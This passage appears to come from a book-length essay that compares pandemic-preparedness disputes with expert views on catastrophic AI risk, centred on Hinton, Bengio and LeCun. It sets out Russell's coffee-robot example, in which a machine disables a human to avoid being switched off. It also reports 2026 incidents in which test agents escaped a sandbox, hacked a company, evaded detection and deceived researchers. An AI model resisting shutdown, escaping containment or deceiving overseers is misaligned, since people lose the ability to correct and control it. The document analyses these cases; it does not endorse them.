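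The board had reviewed the recommendations earlier panels made after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. It found that governments had carried out many of them badly or not at all, according to *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The board blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which leaders make an effort during a serious threat and forget about it afterwards. It proposed seven urgent actions and set targets for September 2020.

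At the launch, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the next influenza pandemic would come sooner or later, and that the most worrying thing about the warning was that it was "not a new message" (WHO, *Global Preparedness Board Annual Report Launch*, 2019). The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. WHO later estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years.

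### A vaccine without a trial

SARS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus, had killed more than 770 people in 2003 before health authorities stopped it. Peter Hotez and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine then developed a vaccine with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It protected laboratory animals, and by 2016 the team had manufactured it and wanted to test it on people. Hotez told NBC News that they "tried like heck" to find investors or grants but could not generate much interest.

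Hotez (2020) explained why companies did not invest in a SARS vaccine in *Beyond Coronaviruses*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 5 March 2020. SARS had stopped spreading, so any vaccine a company made would have gone into a warehouse, and "No one wants to invest in a product designed NOT to be used". Hotez argued that a few million dollars for trials and a stockpile could have saved the world economy $10 billion or even $100 billion, a return of between 10,000 and 100,000 to one.

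These ratios assume a cost of $1 million, so at $3 million the return would be a third as large. A few million dollars would have paid only for early trials of safety and immune response, and nobody could have tested whether the vaccine prevented SARS because the disease was not circulating. It was also unclear whether the vaccine would work against the new virus, which was about 80 per cent similar to the SARS virus. Hotez was applying for grants to find out, so he had an interest in the answer. The general approach did work, as the team later used similar technology to make a COVID-19 vaccine, which India authorised in December 2021.

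A funder in 2016 could not have known that the next pandemic would come from a coronavirus, but could have paid for early trials of vaccines against many different threats. If each trial cost $3 million, a hundred would have cost $300 million, or 3 per cent of Hotez's lower estimate of the losses. A stronger defence of the funders is that the money had other uses. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people every year, so putting a tuberculosis vaccine ahead of one for a disease that had disappeared was not foolish. Proponents of the distraction critique similarly argue that researchers should deal with AI's present harms first.

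Of the three pandemic episodes, this is the clearest case of undone science. Scientists had identified the next step and were ready to take it, but lacked the money. Such work could go unfunded even if nobody doubted the danger or found the subject embarrassing. The lack of grants for AI safety before 2015 may therefore need no special explanation, such as the subject's association with science fiction. But the vaccine case explains the behaviour of funders much better than that of researchers, because Hotez's team asked for money and failed to get it, whereas most computer scientists never asked for money to work on AI safety.

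### Preparedness funding after COVID-19

Governments spent heavily on vaccines and surveillance during the pandemic, but the United States has since cut back. In May 2025 it cancelled a contract with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. In August it began to wind down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had made for COVID-19. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that such vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections and that the money would go to other types. Many vaccine researchers disagreed. The United States also left WHO in January 2026. In September, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) urged President Trump to restore the White House's biodefence capacity and update its national strategies.

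Fading interest explains only part of this, since the administration also distrusted some of the vaccines and institutions it stopped paying for. Still, the board's cycle suggests that the funders who gave money to AI safety after ChatGPT may also lose interest. They may do so more slowly, because AI systems keep becoming more capable, whereas an outbreak ends.

### How the droplet theory became orthodox

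An infected person breathes out particles of many sizes. The largest fall within a metre or two, so people can avoid them by keeping their distance. The smaller ones, called aerosols, can float for minutes or hours and build up in a badly ventilated room, so people need fresh air, filters and close-fitting masks to protect themselves. On 28 March 2020 WHO announced on Twitter that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne" and called claims to the contrary misinformation. WHO was wrong, and its mistake probably made the pandemic worse. Schools, for example, spent heavily on plastic screens when opening the windows would have done more good.

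*What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces WHO's confidence to a campaign against the belief that foul air, or "miasma", caused epidemics. Physicians had held this belief for most of history, but nineteenth-century scientists showed that cholera spreads through water and malaria through mosquitoes. Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, then argued in a 1910 book that most common infections pass by touch or by droplets sprayed at close range. He had a practical reason to play down airborne spread, because in his experience people would not learn to avoid contact while they were convinced that the air carried disease.

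Chapin's main evidence was that people catch infections most easily from someone nearby. This fits both the droplet and aerosol theories, because aerosols are also most concentrated close to the person who breathes them out, as smoke is around a smoker. Later researchers repeated the mistake. When American military doctors reduced crowding in barracks and saw less illness, they took this as support for droplets.

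In the 1930s, the engineer William Wells and the physician Mildred Wells suspected that measles and tuberculosis were airborne, and opponents accused them of reviving miasma theory. In 1962, William Wells and two colleagues proved that tuberculosis was airborne. They piped air from a tuberculosis ward to 150 guinea pigs for two years, and about three animals a month became infected. No animals became infected in a second group, whose air passed under ultraviolet light that killed the bacteria. Nobody had demanded comparable proof for diseases that doctors attributed to droplets. Researchers did not prove that measles was airborne until the 1980s.

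The profession was also wrong about the boundary between falling droplets and floating aerosols. WHO's guidance put it at 5 microns, or five-thousandths of a millimetre, but the correct figure is about 100 microns, which William Wells had published in 1934. Five microns is the size below which particles reach the deepest part of the lung, where tuberculosis starts, and researchers in the 1960s seem to have confused the two thresholds. A 100-micron particle is 8,000 times as heavy as a 5-micron one. Aerosol scientists knew the correct boundary, but infection-control specialists seldom consulted them.

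### The health authorities' evidence

WHO's advisers did have evidence for their view. Conly, Seto and colleagues set it out in August 2020 in *Use of medical face masks versus particulate respirators*. An infected person passed the virus to two to three others on average, compared with 12 to 18 for measles. Within households, only 3 to 10 per cent of contacts caught it. One patient with a frequent cough spent 35 hours on an open hospital ward before diagnosis, and none of the 120 exposed staff and patients is known to have become infected. No laboratory had yet grown live virus from air samples.

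Conly and colleagues also cited trials in which respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter out aerosols, protected health workers from influenza no better than ordinary medical masks. Respirators can cause skin problems and fatigue, and many people wear them incorrectly. Hospitals that needed respirators for the riskiest procedures were also running out of them.

Most of these observations fit airborne spread as well. Tuberculosis is less contagious than COVID-19, yet it spreads only through the air. A small share of infected people caused most COVID-19 infections, so an ordinary patient would often infect nobody, however the virus spread, and a single ward where nobody was infected is weak evidence against airborne spread. Laboratories had also failed to grow measles virus from air, even though measles was by then accepted as airborne. A shortage of respirators is a good reason to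 ration them, but it isn't evidence about how a virus spreads.

### Excluding the aerosol scientists

On 6 July 2020, 238 scientists published an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021) collected the reactions in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*. One member of WHO's infection-control committee said that most of the signatories were "chemists, engineers, owners of ventilation companies" who did not broadly understand how diseases spread. An official who ran the committee's secretariat asked why such theories came mainly from engineers and aerobiologists when most clinicians and epidemiologists disagreed. WHO commissioned a review of the evidence on airborne spread, and none of its authors was an aerosol scientist.

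This is the clearest boundary-work in the pandemic case. The committee's members questioned the signatories' professions, although aerosol scientists study how particles move through air. WHO's advisers were wrong about the virus, unlike Edinburgh's anatomists, who were right about phrenology when they made a similar complaint.

Greenhalgh and Jimenez both took part in the dispute, and Greenhalgh co-wrote the history by Jimenez and colleagues. But WHO's chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, reached much the same conclusion about the delay. In a 2022 interview reproduced by Medical Brief, she said WHO should have called the virus airborne much earlier, "based on the available evidence".

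Professional loyalty was one of several causes. Sandman (2022), a risk communication specialist, points out that WHO usually sees its role as certifying expert consensus and leaves new and tentative ideas to others. Jimenez and colleagues add that governments preferred advising people to wash their hands over paying to ventilate public buildings, and that officials who had dismissed airborne spread as misinformation would be embarrassed to accept it.

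Japan's government, by contrast, asked people on 9 March 2020 to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close conversation, and said it did not yet have enough evidence of how much this would help. Its main adviser on the policy, a physician, had worked with a mathematician to study clusters of cases. Japan had also kept up contact tracing for tuberculosis, so its health officers were used to dealing with an airborne disease.

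WHO changed its position gradually. It began promoting ventilation in November 2020 without explaining why, accepted in April 2021 that aerosols were important, and plainly described the virus as airborne on a web page in December 2021. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention acknowledged airborne spread on its website in September 2020, removed the statement three days later, and accepted the importance of aerosols in May 2021. CIDRAP's *Global health groups propose new terminology for pathogens* describes an agreement in April 2024 between WHO and four public health agencies to drop the old size boundary. The five organizations did not recommend full airborne precautions, partly because some countries would struggle to obtain or afford the equipment.

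The discredited miasma theory had made doctors wary of claims that disease spreads through the air, much as the AI winters had made AI researchers wary of predictions about very capable machines. Doctors then demanded far more proof of airborne spread than of droplet spread, as the identity explanation predicts. But aerosol scientists could cite measurements and outbreaks, while Bostrom and Russell had no comparable evidence in 2014. Most of the medical authorities accepted airborne spread within two years.

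### Experiments that could start a pandemic

Some virologists do research that might cause a catastrophe. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines a gain of function as a genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Such changes often occur naturally, and much of the research on them is harmless. The dispute is about experiments that could make a dangerous pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Researchers say this work helps them recognise threatening strains in nature and design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory or someone could misuse the published results.

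In late 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but very rarely passed from one person to another. A US government advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. In January 2012 leading influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of research, which they extended to a year. During the halt, the board changed its mind after seeing revised papers, and *Nature* and *Science* published them.

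The biologists who met in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA had paused before doing the most worrying experiments, but the influenza researchers paused after doing theirs and decided for themselves when to resume.

The US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at its own laboratories. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and set up a panel at the health department to review the riskiest proposals. The agency that wanted to fund a project decided whether to send it to the panel.

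Experts disagreed enormously about the danger. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and a colleague, Thomas Inglesby, started from the safety record of American high-containment laboratories, which had about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They assumed that an infection with an altered influenza virus would have a 5 to 60 per cent chance of spreading widely. For one laboratory working for one year, this gives:

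- Lower estimate: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000
- Upper estimate: 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 800

Fouchier replied that his own laboratory took much stricter precautions than average, and calculated that its work would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. His figure is more than three million times lower than the lower estimate. He was right that the record of laboratories in general may not apply to a particular one. But the chance that his calculation contained a mistake, or that someone would ignore a precaution, was far greater than one in 33 billion.

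Of the pandemic disputes, this one has the conflict of interest most like the one in AI. Fouchier understood the experiments better than almost anyone, and his career depended on them. Many AI researchers are in the same position. Lipsitch, also a respected expert on infectious disease, did speak out, so the conflict did not silence the whole profession, but it is a reason to have somebody else check the estimate.

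### The ban of 2026

COVID-19 made the dispute political. Some people think the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, while others think the evidence favours spread from animals. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to stop federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. At the signing, according to Reason (2025), the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that the public could now say "no, don't take this risk". The order also called for a new policy within months, but the deadlines passed without one.

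The White House approved a policy on high-risk life sciences research on 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes a ban on federal funding for research that poses the highest risks to society without matching benefits. It replaces a 2024 policy, and an independent body is to review potentially dangerous research. Officials planned to put the policy into effect in mid-November. In August, NIH proposed replacing the safety guidelines that grew out of the 1975 Asilomar meeting with a policy covering all biohazards.

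The new rules cover any pathogen, while earlier ones covered only a limited list. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes seven banned categories of research. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter oversight, thought the wording was so unclear that the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

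Virologists may underestimate the danger of their own experiments, but officials who discount their advice may stop work that would help in the next pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology made this objection in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, and one of the society's officers argued for spending more on safe laboratories and training instead.

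The US government can stop much of this research by refusing to pay for it. Privately funded experiments fall outside the ban for now, although an interagency group will consider how to regulate them. In AI, a ban on federal grants would stop some university research but would not reach most of the important work, because companies pay for the most capable systems.

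## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: similar careers, different conclusions

In the dispute over altered viruses, Ron Fouchier made such viruses and Marc Lipsitch did not, so their judgement is hard to separate from their interests. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are more alike. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning, and they had similar technical knowledge and equally good reasons to be proud of the technology. After ChatGPT appeared, Hinton and Bengio warned that AI might escape human control or kill everyone, while LeCun dismissed the danger. Three people are a very small sample, but the prize had grouped them before they were known for disagreeing about catastrophe.

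### Decades on the margins

All three worked on neural networks, which consist of simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strength of the connections. Bengio and LeCun also worked together at Bell Labs, according to O'Reilly's *Yoshua Bengio*. Bengio tells the history of neural networks in an interview with Ford in *Architects of Intelligence*. LeCun discovered backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting the connections, at about the same time as Hinton and a colleague. By the late 1990s neural networks were "not trendy" and very few groups still studied them. Hinton found a way to train deeper networks in about 2006. In 2012 his group greatly reduced the error rate on ImageNet with a type of network that LeCun had developed, and most vision researchers switched to such networks within a couple of years.

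Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all knew from experience that most of a field could be wrong. This might have made them more receptive to another small group with an unfashionable idea, but it could equally have taught them to trust their own technical instincts when others disagreed.

Their careers differed mainly in who employed them after 2012. Hinton joined Google and LeCun joined Facebook, later renamed Meta. Bengio remained a full-time professor at the University of Montreal, although he also helped found the company Element AI, as Knight (2018) noted in *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future*.

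### What they said before ChatGPT

*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) describes a conversation between Hinton and Nick Bostrom. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and thought political systems would use it "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

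Hinton's answer, that he found the problem too interesting to give up, fits none of the three explanations well. The identity explanation would lead us to expect him to claim that his work would do good, but he did not. He did not mention grants or papers either. The distant date supports the judgement explanation, but only for loss of control, since he thought governments were already trying to abuse similar technology.

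Bengio was more reassuring. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him about machines that improve themselves. Bengio replied that researchers did not build AI that way. He said learning systems improved very slowly, from millions of examples and in very specialised ways, and that the machines were "still so stupid". He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and unemployment.

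Bengio was nevertheless listening to people who worried about loss of control. In a forum discussion of that interview, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a doctoral student in his lab, apparently David Krueger, wrote that they had talked about the issue several times and that Bengio "has moved". In January 2017 Bengio attended a conference on beneficial AI where participants drew up a set of principles. He told Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, that he particularly enjoyed the economists. He had therefore encountered the argument before he later changed his mind.

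### The argument about the coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which humans got from evolution and machines would not have. LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, Bengio and others joined the discussion. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces what they wrote.

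Russell answered with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and that the chance of a switch-off is 1 per cent. The robot's expected reward is then:

- If it leaves the human alone: 0.99 × 1 = 0.99
- If it presses the button: 1

The robot does better by pressing the button, however small the chance that it will be switched off. This is true even if it has no survival instinct or desire for power. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

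Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. In the same example, if pressing the button gave other people a 5 per cent chance of stopping the robot, pressing it would be worth only 0.95, and the robot would do better to leave the human alone. This is a sound objection to the claim that robots will generally attack people, but it is reassuring only while people are strong enough to retaliate. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could protect itself without harming anyone, for example by putting a force field around its off switch. Russell said he also wanted to avoid a robot that nobody could switch off.

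LeCun had five replies:

1. The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.
3. A competent designer would include a way to add new safeguards later.
4. Even a superintelligent machine is vulnerable to physical attack, just as people are to viruses.
5. A second machine, built only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

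The second and third replies are the most important. If a designer takes 10 points from the robot for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − 10 = −9, so the robot no longer does it. But the designer has to think of the penalty first. LeCun's answer was that people could add it after something went wrong, as they had with seat belts. That works if the machine accepts the correction, and a machine that pursues its existing goal has a reason not to. The first reply covers only goals that come to an end, and keeping an office supplied with coffee is not one of them. The fifth assumes that people can give the second machine the right goal.

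LeCun cited Facebook as an example of successful correction. The company had stopped maximising clicks when it saw the side effects. Russell thought the example proved his own point, because competent engineers had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both were right about what had happened, but the system did not resist when the company changed its objective, so the example could not settle whether a more capable system would.

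Bengio tried to mediate by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. A 0.1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. Bengio thought that a solution was likely but not certain, that such machines were "not for tomorrow", and that it was "not too early" to start thinking about them.

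LeCun also argued that the debate was premature, however future machines might behave. He wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without pursuing any objective. Nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies for reaching a goal in the real world. Until someone had at least the beginnings of one, he thought, people were "arguing about the sex of angels".

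A later critique, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, found no sign that the participants had significantly changed their minds. The exchange shows that Bengio and LeCun already disagreed in 2019. Both thought dangerous machines were far off, but Bengio was much less sure that people would be able to control them.

### Bengio's change of mind

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. In August 2023 Bengio published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an account of how they had affected him. He began by correcting a BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work, because he had never said that he did.

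In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument intellectually but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally", and continued his research on giving neural networks the ability to reason. He later explained that human-level AI had seemed "decades to centuries away", that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening, and that he had expected society to benefit from AI long before it became dangerous. He also thought future systems would probably work quite differently, which made it hard to design safety measures for them. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he considered the objection that nobody could have written rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers, and answered, "I used to think exactly like this".

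Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 was visibly better at reasoning, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had meanwhile spent more than two years on a method that might supply the reasoning these models still lacked. He concluded with 90 per cent confidence that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

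Bengio took a further reason to worry from Hinton. Computers can share what they have learned far faster than people can, since speech carries only about 39 bits per second. A machine that learned by the same principles as a person would therefore soon know much more. That spring, Bengio signed an open letter calling for more caution, read more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

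The order of events supports the judgement explanation. Bengio had known the argument about control for years, but it began to trouble him only once he thought the machines were near. The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys also forecast earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022.

Experts could have learned much of what ChatGPT showed from its forerunner GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. Krueger later wrote that GPT-3 had changed people's views "somewhat". ChatGPT may have had more effect partly because, like the Jupiter comet, it let people see what they had only read about. GPT-4's better reasoning gave them stronger grounds for revising their forecasts.

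Bengio also gave a psychological explanation. He wrote that most people want to see themselves as good and find it painful to think their work may have contributed to something very destructive, so they look for reassuring arguments instead. He said that he himself had been "somehow looking the other way". His account is nearly the same as the identity explanation, and as a leader of the field he was well placed to know how its members felt.

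But people who change their minds about something important often look for a hidden motive behind their old view, and Bengio's account of his has become harsher over time. In an October 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning, believing what I needed to believe". He was asking employees of AI companies to consider whether they were doing the same, and a story of self-deception suited that purpose, as he was also recruiting for his own non-profit.

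His recollections of his earlier forecast also vary. The essay puts it at decades to centuries and the FAQ at 20 to 100 years. When Ford asked him for a date in 2018, he refused to give one because "we have no clue", and said only that it would not happen in the next few years. The essay and the FAQ also attach different levels of confidence, 90 and 95 per cent, to the same range of 5 to 20 years. These small discrepancies show that the figures were rough impressions. His earlier view was also an ordinary one, close to the typical forecast in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Motivated reasoning might have made him less willing to question that estimate, but he could have reached it without any.

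### Hinton's departure from Google

Hinton, then 75, left Google in May 2023 after working there part-time for a decade. He told *MIT Technology Review*'s Heaven that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reports that he said he wanted to discuss the technology's dangers without having to think about the consequences for the company. He also said Google had acted very responsibly. WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers* repeats his remark to *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he had not.

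Hinton's resignation from Google is direct evidence that an employer can affect what a researcher says. By his own account, he had only just changed his mind, so it doesn't show that Google had kept him quiet for years. A younger researcher who held the same opinion but needed the salary might well have stayed and said less.

In December 2025 he described his earlier motives differently, telling Zhao (2025) that when he started in AI he had believed it would mostly be a force for good, and that he felt regret only with hindsight. This and his answer to Bostrom can both be true, since he had started decades before that conversation. But someone who read only the later interview would not learn that in 2015 he had expected governments to use AI against people and had continued his work anyway.

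### LeCun's technical case

LeCun left Meta to start a company, AMI Labs, because he thinks large language models are a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on LeCun's alternative, which he calls world models. A language model learns mainly to predict text, whereas a world model is meant to predict what will happen in its surroundings, including the effects of its own actions, so that it can plan.

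LeCun applied this view to catastrophic risk at a meeting in Seoul in October 2026, according to the Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He said existing AI was not intelligent enough to control humanity and did not properly understand the physical world. Outside mathematics and software development, he said, it mostly reproduced knowledge people had already collected. He expected progress to come gradually in many areas, so no machine would suddenly appear with superhuman powers. He thought that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft.

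LeCun's strongest point is that progress will be gradual, which would let people learn from small failures first, as Rohin Shah also expected. But his exception for mathematics and software is a large one, because an AI system that is very good with software could break into other computers without understanding everyday physics.

LeCun's technical argument is reassuring only about existing systems. If AMI Labs succeeds, it will build some of the capabilities he says AI would need to be dangerously autonomous. His confidence would then have to rest on his 2019 argument that competent designers will include safeguards and correct their mistakes.

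### Reactions to the rogue agents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, an enclosure meant to isolate them from other computers, and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun says such agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blames sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers the incidents entirely preventable.

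Bengio disagreed about what the agents had done. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published that September, he wrote that agents had tried to evade detection and coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Hinton says that people had told the agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents also conspired to deceive the researchers. Although a bad sandbox explains how agents got out, it does not explain why they would hide their escape.

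Even LeCun's account of the incident gives Russell some support, because Russell had warned about machines that do exactly what people ask for, with results they do not want. In 2019 LeCun argued that nobody would be foolish enough to build a very powerful machine without proper safeguards, but by 2026 he was saying that leading companies did not understand basic computer security. He can still argue that the agents were too limited to cause a catastrophe, but he has less reason to assume that the people who build stronger ones will be careful.

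Hinton now repeats the argument that Russell made with the coffee robot. He says a moderately intelligent machine asked to reduce carbon dioxide might decide to get rid of people, though a really intelligent one would realise that nobody had meant this. He worries that machines mainly pursue the goals people give them, not people's welfare. He addressed a briefing for US senators in September 2026, and he wants independent evaluators to test new models. Politicians who would once have ignored this argument now hear it from a Nobel laureate, as the identity explanation predicts, but they have also read about the escaped agents.

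凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026) summarises a BBC interview in which Hinton said that a 10 per cent chance of extinction did not seem unreasonable, but that nobody knew how to estimate it. He had once thought such a disaster might be 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now thought it might be 10 or less. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figures were unscientific, Hinton told *The Guardian* that he was not making a prediction but wanted to convey that the risk was serious. He compared it to being told that a car had a 10 per cent chance of overturning. Huang's complaint is fair if people treat the figure as a measurement, but caution doesn't require a precise probability.

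Of the three, Bengio has changed his work the most. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts LawZero's funding from the Canadian and German governments at 300 million Canadian dollars. In his October letter he described briefing the UN Security Council, and wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. He still wants AI companies to slow down.

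### Why LeCun differs

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun all spent their careers on the same technology, so if the pain of doubting one's life's work explains why Bengio took so long to change his mind, it should have affected the other two just as strongly. Saying that Bengio and Hinton overcame the pain and LeCun has not would fit any combination of opinions, so it explains nothing until someone can predict who will overcome it. The two who changed their minds also have identities to protect. Bengio's present work depends on the danger being real, while LeCun's depends on language models being a dead end.

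Differences in judgement explain the split better, because the three disagreed about specific claims. Carlsmith's first premise is that very capable systems become possible, and ChatGPT made Hinton and Bengio think this would happen soon. LeCun disagreed because he thinks language models lack something essential. The third premise is that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Bengio considered this a real possibility in 2019, when LeCun was already confident that it was false. If a machine's expected arrival moves forward by thirty years, someone who is unsure whether it can be controlled has much more reason to worry than someone who is almost certain that it can.

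This explains why the same events changed Bengio's mind and not LeCun's, but not why they started with different opinions about control. Neither had decisive evidence in 2019. Temperament, politics and friendships may all have contributed, but the public record offers no good way to measure their influence. LeCun's language suggests that he reacts to the people making the argument as well as to the argument itself. He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", called effective altruism "super toxic" and described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "deluded". This looks like what Gieryn called boundary-work, but LeCun's technical objections are older than these remarks and do not depend on them.

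Ordinary academic incentives explain very little here. All three had more prestige than almost anyone in the field and could have worked on safety whenever they liked. Their employers are a more plausible influence, since LeCun worked for a company that profited from AI, and Hinton has said that working for one affected what he could say. But Bengio, a professor, was free to act on Russell's book in 2019 and did not. LeCun did not become more worried after leaving Meta, though this is an imperfect test of his employer's influence because he now has his own company to promote.

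Michael Jordan holds much the same view as LeCun but works in the public sector. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who supervised Bengio's postdoctoral work at MIT, is now full-time at Inria, a French public research institute. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, he calls superintelligence a "science-fiction term" and says that treating it as the main subject of public discussion does serious harm.

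## The 2023 extinction statement and the charge of distraction

Michael Jordan's complaint that talk of superintelligence does harm was already common in 2023. That spring, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement naming human extinction as a danger of AI. Opponents replied that the signatories were drawing attention away from people AI was already hurting.

### An open letter and a single sentence

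The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, appeared about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. By 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000, but the laboratories did not pause.

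Besides loss of control, the letter's signatories worried about propaganda and lost jobs. They asked for audits, watermarks on synthetic material and legal liability for harm. Their evidence for AI's "profound risks" included "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about large language models. Two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, were prominent critics of the catastrophe argument, so the institute was relying on research by people who rejected its priorities.

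On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, asked for much less. Signatories to its *Statement on AI Risk* agreed only that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The 22-word statement gives no date, probability, cause or remedy. People could sign it whether they feared engineered viruses or rogue machines, and whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent or 50. This made a long list of names possible, but a signature shows little about which version of the catastrophe argument a person accepts.

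The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. They wrote that people could find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those concerns. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, they said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming extreme.

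### Who signed from universities

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both recently become alarmed, headed the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories. Stuart Russell signed, as did two of his co-authors on the off-switch game, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Other signatories included the heads of computer science at Stanford and Michigan, Mehran Sahami and Michael Wellman, and the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. People from other fields also signed, including Russell Schweickart, a former astronaut who campaigns for defences against asteroids.

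Three participants in the 2009 AAAI panel signed the statement. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman had chaired the panel and reported "overall skepticism" about loss of control. David McAllester had taken the danger seriously at the time.

More than a dozen assistant professors signed the statement, although tenured professors should have spoken first if fear for their careers had kept academics quiet. Junior researchers apparently did not think signing was very risky by then, and Hinton and Bengio may have made it safer for them. Signing also took only a few minutes, whereas changing research subject can take years, so the signatures are weak evidence about whether incentives still discouraged the work. The signatures were not all independent judgements either. At least ten of the AI scientists who signed worked at the University of Toronto, Hinton's university, and colleagues may well have persuaded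 one another.

### What a professor could now say

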